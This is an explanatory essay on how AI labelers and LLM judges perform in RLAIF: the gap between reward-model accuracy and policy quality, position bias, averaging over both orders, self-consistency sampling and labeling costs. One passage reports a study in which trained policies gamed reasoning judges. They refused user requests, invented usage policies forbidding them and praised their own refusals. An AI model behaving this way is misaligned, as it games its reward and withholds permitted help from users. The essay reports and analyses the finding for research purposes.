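People tend to favor longer summaries, so the team also estimated the result for summaries of equal length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and set the ratio to 1. With this adjustment, the 59% fell to 55%.

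The uncorrected result is statistically significant, but the test covers only the difference between these two policies. Each prompt had only one training run, so the test can't show how much two policies trained on the same labels would differ. The team also chose a checkpoint for each policy partly by reading roughly a dozen outputs. They acknowledge that two policies are too few for a general conclusion.

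Other results in the same paper give more reason for caution. The table lists every summary policy trained with a reward model that learned from a single source of labels. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out human comparisons in which the reward model scored the preferred summary higher. The last two columns show how often evaluators preferred each policy to the supervised model it started from.

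| Source of labels | Agreement | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate | Win rate, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large, Base | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Large, Detailed with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |
| The same, in the main experiment | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small, Detailed with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| Human annotators | n/a | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |

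The second and third rows describe the same recipe, but their win rates differ by 4 points, the same gap as between the two prompts. In the fourth row, PaLM 2 Extra-Small had by far the lowest agreement, yet its labels produced a policy that beat the starting model 68% of the time, more often than the policy trained on Base labels from the much larger labeler. These win rates come from different evaluation sessions, so small gaps between rows mean little. Still, if a 1.9-point difference in agreement noticeably affected the policy, one would expect a difference of more than 13 points to have an obvious effect.

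### When the more accurate reward model trains the worse policy

Of the reward models in the first two rows, the one trained on Base labels matched human preferences 3.7 points more often but produced the policy that evaluators liked less. On helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels was also 8.2 points more accurate than the one trained on AI labels, but evaluators liked the two resulting policies about equally. The Google team concludes that accuracy is correlated with a reward model's usefulness but may not reflect it well.

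One possible reason is that accuracy is measured on held-out summaries from earlier models, whereas during reinforcement learning the reward model scores what the policy writes as it trains. Two reward models can be equally accurate on the held-out summaries but differ greatly in how well they score the policy's output.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a gap of this kind. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for human preferences and fine-tuned smaller Qwen 3 judges to imitate it, some with reasoning and some without. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the large model. Policies trained against the judges that did not reason got higher and higher scores from those judges, while the large model's ratings of them fell. The large model rated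 the policies trained against reasoning judges very highly.

The policies earned those high ratings by learning to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment praising the refusal. Other judges also favored these responses. A small Llama model trained this way won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Google test is less prone to this kind of error because people compared the final summaries. Its training also penalized policies for drifting from the starting model, a penalty that Liu and colleagues left out by default.

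That penalty suggests another explanation for the reversed order. Accuracy counts only which summary gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it is. The Google team's training objective weights the reward $r$ by $1-\beta$ and the drift penalty by $\beta$, with $\beta = 0.05$. The policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

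where $x$ is the post, $y$ a summary and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the starting model. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows what the size of the rewards does. Doubling every reward has about the same effect as halving the penalty, so the policy moves further from where it began.

Reasoning tends to push soft labels toward 0 and 1, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes no clamping to limit this. Training on the labels made with reasoning may therefore have led the reward model to give larger score differences, which gave the policy a stronger training signal. The second policy could then have won because its labels were more confident, even though its reward model ranked fewer pairs correctly. Clamping both sets of labels to the same range and training several policies on each would test this.

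## Position bias and averaging over repeated judgments

The order of the candidates in the prompt can alone determine which one some models prefer, so the Google team averaged the labeler's soft labels over both orders.

### The swap test

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* measures position bias as the share of pairs on which the labeler picks the same position, first or second, in both orders of the two summaries. A labeler that does this has chosen a different summary each time. The measurement used the Detailed prompt with reasoning.

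| PaLM 2 labeler | Agreement | Same position in both orders | Position it favored in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 18% | first, 94% of the time |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% | second, 91% of the time |
| Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | second, 99% of the time |

The team suggests that position bias is one reason smaller labelers agree with people less often, but it is unlikely to be the only one, since Small is barely more biased than Large and scores 4.2 points lower. Extra-Small is so strongly biased that it answers "2" about 77% of the time. It gives that answer in both orders on 55% of pairs, and in one of the two orders on the 44% where it picks the same summary both times. The direction of the bias also differs between sizes, so a developer can't correct for it by always discounting the first candidate.

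Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, studied 15 language-model judges on 22 tasks, with over 150,000 judgments. They tested whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether it keeps its choice when the candidate responses swap places, and whether it tends to favor one position. Chance did not explain the bias, which varied widely between judges and tasks. The quality gap between the candidates strongly affected the bias, while the length of the texts had little influence.

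That makes sense, because a slight preference for one position can reverse a close call but not a clear one. The result of a swap test therefore depends on how close the pairs are as well as on the labeler. The full training data included closer pairs than the high-confidence ones the Google team tested, so Large probably picked the same position in both orders on more than 18% of the training pairs.

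### Averaging the two orders

Suppose the labeler gives summary A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. A wins the first comparison and B wins the second. A's average probability is 0.575, so A wins overall because its margin in the first comparison is larger than B's in the second.

A simple model shows why this works. Let $c$ be the labeler's preference for A based on content, and $b$ the advantage of being first, both measured in log-odds. The two probabilities for A are then $\sigma(c+b)$ and $\sigma(c-b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the example, $c$ is about 0.32 and $b$ about 0.52. Because $1-\sigma(c-b) = \sigma(b-c)$,

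$$\frac{\sigma(c+b) + \sigma(c-b)}{2} > \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad c > 0$$

The average therefore favors the summary that the labeler prefers on content, however large the bias. But a large bias pulls the soft label toward 0.5. With $c = 0.5$ and no bias, the label for A would be 0.62. With $b = 3$, the two calls give 0.97 and 0.08, which average to only 0.52. If $c$ is zero, the average is exactly 0.5 and favors neither summary.

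Real labelers don't fit the model perfectly. When the prompt asks for reasoning, the labeler writes a new rationale for each order, so its judgment of the content can change too. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for longer or more cheerful text, because that preference applies to a candidate in either position and is therefore part of $c$.

The weakened labels may help explain why Extra-Small's labels trained such a good policy despite their low agreement. When a labeler picks whichever response is shown second, with about equal confidence in both orders, the averaged label is close to 0.5, so a wrong pick lowers the agreement score but does little harm to the reward model.

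Rating one text at a time avoids position bias. In a variant called direct-RLAIF, the Google team had Extra-Small rate each summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the one trained on Extra-Small's pairwise labels 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. The team attributed this to the reward model losing information and going out of date as the policy changes. The absence of position bias could also have contributed.

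### How much averaging adds

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives no agreement score for a single order, but the swap test limits what it could have been. If the labeler picks the same position twice, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the human label, so a single order is right on half of these pairs. On all other pairs, averaging leaves the winner unchanged. Let $s$ be the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts and $a$ the share of those on which the averaged label picks the human's choice. Then

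$$\text{gain from averaging} = s\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If averaging resolves the contradictions no better than a coin flip, the gain is zero. The labeler is unlikely to do better on pairs where it contradicts itself than on the rest, so $a$ should be no higher than its overall agreement. For Large, the gain would then be at most 0.18 × (0.78 − 0.50), or about 5 points, which puts its agreement in a single order between 73% and 78%. The limit is also about 5 points for Small and about 7 for Extra-Small. Averaging may therefore have mattered more than the wording of the prompt, which added at most 1.9 points on summaries.

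Wang and colleagues measured the gain for other judges. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B reached 56.7% accuracy when they took a verdict from each response order and combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the two probability distributions before picking a winner. The difference comes from ties, which earn half a point. Combining verdicts produces a tie whenever the two contradict each other. The paper's accuracy and error figures imply that about 77% of pairs tied under this method, compared with about 2% when the probabilities were averaged.

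A single order also scores half a point on average on such a pair. The 16.4-point difference is therefore roughly the gain from averaging compared with a single call. By the formula above, averaging resolved about seven in ten of the contradictions correctly. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 to 1.0 points from the same change.

Feng and colleagues found similar differences between judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the answers produced inconsistent judgments on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen 3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

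Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning before the verdict increases severe position bias. This is consistent with reasoning making judges less uncertain. When the order of the answers is swapped, a judge that would have moved from 0.55 to 0.45 in its probability for one answer may move from 0.98 to 0.03 if it has argued for a different answer each time. The average is still near 0.5, but tiny differences between two extreme numbers decide the winner. This doesn't conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that most judges were more consistent on easy pairs when they explained their verdicts, because reasoning can make reversals rarer while making the remaining ones more extreme.

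### Position bias in newer judges

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language-model judges on 439 questions. They measured how often verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the two answers, then subtracted how often verdicts changed when they sent the same prompt again. For the two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, this left 21 and 37 reversals per 100 pairs, though the paper's text doesn't match the two figures to the models. For five 2026 models, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it left at most 6. Two of the five, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, changed about 9% of their verdicts on an identical prompt, so for them random variation now matters more than order.

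Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The Google labeler works similarly when it doesn't reason first. All eight models had a position bias, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Jev had 8 reversals per 100 and Tev1 had 24. Averaging both orders changed the models' accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points, close to the range estimated above for PaLM 2 Large.

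Averaging did not remove the models' other biases. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models also reacted to tone, and all five penalized the better answer when it contained padding. Some of the rewritten answers may have been less clear, so bias may not explain all of the drop in accuracy.

Other recent results are less reassuring about position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) covers a task similar to Google's, rating summaries from the SummEval collection. Swapping the order of the summaries affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments. The model picked the summary shown second both times in 794 of these, and the one shown first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 affected judgments, with a much weaker preference for the summary shown second.

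In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs from WP-Bench, a set of long texts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges by how far the first candidate's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Reversals in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a low figure doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. These studies suggest that the strongest judges have little position bias, but that a developer still needs to run the swap test on the model and task they're using.

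### Sampling several rationales

To test self-consistency, the Google team sampled 4 or 16 rationales for each order and averaged the resulting soft labels. Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At 0 the labeler always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely. On summaries, with the Detailed preamble, agreement fell at every setting:

| Rationales per order | Temperature | Agreement |
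|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

With 4 rationales, the scores were within 0.4 points of those with 16. Averaging reduces the randomness of relying on one rationale, but it can't help when most of the labeler's rationales favor the wrong summary. Suppose each rationale leads to the human's choice with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority of 15 rationales then matches that choice 79% of the time. On a pair where the probability is 0.4, the majority matches it only 21% of the time. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, agreement stays at 50% however many rationales the labeler writes.

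This can explain why 16 samples did no better than 4, but not why both did worse than one. The team suspects that random sampling produces poorer rationales. In one example, the post is about adopted kittens with a parasite, and only summary 1 gives the diagnosis, Giardia. At temperature 1.0, the labeler wrongly credited summary 2 with this detail and preferred that summary. But the team found no common pattern when it read more rationales.

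The experiment changed both the number of rationales and the way the labeler generated them. The paper doesn't report a score for one rationale sampled at temperature 0.7, which would show whether averaging recovered some of the agreement lost to random sampling. Self-consistency could also improve the soft labels while lowering agreement, because an average over 16 rationales preserves more of the labeler's uncertainty than a single rationale. The team did not train a policy on these labels.

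### Weighing the votes

A paper at ICML 2026 deals with how to combine repeated judgments. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked reasoning models to vote for A, B or a tie, with half the votes in each order. A majority vote treats 7 to 5 and 9 to 3 alike. Their method uses the margin

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{n_A + 1}{n_B + 1}$$

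where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for each candidate. It is 0.14 for 7 to 5 and 0.46 for 9 to 3. The probabilities of A, B and a tie are then proportional to $e^{\beta m}$, $e^{-\beta m}$ and $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ depends on the share of tie votes. Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and the terms of $\eta$ to a small labeled sample, typically 50 to 100 pairs. Their rule counts mistaking A for B as twice as bad as mistaking either for a tie, which amounts to naming a winner only when its probability exceeds one half.

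With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the share of correct answers was:

| Test set | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |

On the first three sets, which come from RewardBench 2, more votes helped only after calibration. Much of the improvement came from recognizing ties. On factuality, the correct answer was a tie for 53% of pairs, but majority voting called a tie on only about 6%.

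The Google task has no ties, so this method would not have raised its agreement score. With two options and a positive $\beta$, the more probable candidate is always the one with more votes. Calibration could still improve the soft labels by learning from human labels how much confidence to place in a 9-to-3 vote.

A tie option can also reduce position bias. On 336 pairs of translations that people had judged equal, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first translation in 57% of calls when it had to pick one. When it could call a tie, the first translation made up 53% of its non-tie choices (220 of 419). But its tie rate ranged from 12.4% to 37.6% across three wordings of the same request.

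### The cost of asking again

The Google team's estimate of $0.06 per AI label covers judging each pair of summaries in both orders. It uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, although the labeler was PaLM 2. A prompt of 830 tokens at $0.03 per thousand and a rationale of 61 tokens at $0.06 per thousand come to 2.9 cents, and judging the pair again in the second order doubles that. A human label costs $0.67 because the annotation service charged about 11 cents per 50 words, and a post with its two summaries averages 304 words.

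The AI cost estimate leaves out the call in which the labeler rereads the prompt and its rationale before giving a verdict. At full price, that call would bring the total to about 11 cents, still a sixth of the human price. But self-consistency with 16 rationales takes 32 calls per pair, by the team's count. At 2.9 cents each, those calls cost about 91 cents, more than the human label.

Prices have since fallen considerably. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the five 2026 language models cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgments, so judging a thousand pairs in both orders costs between $0.62 and about $15, compared with $57 under the Google estimate. With the cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 32 calls cost about one cent.
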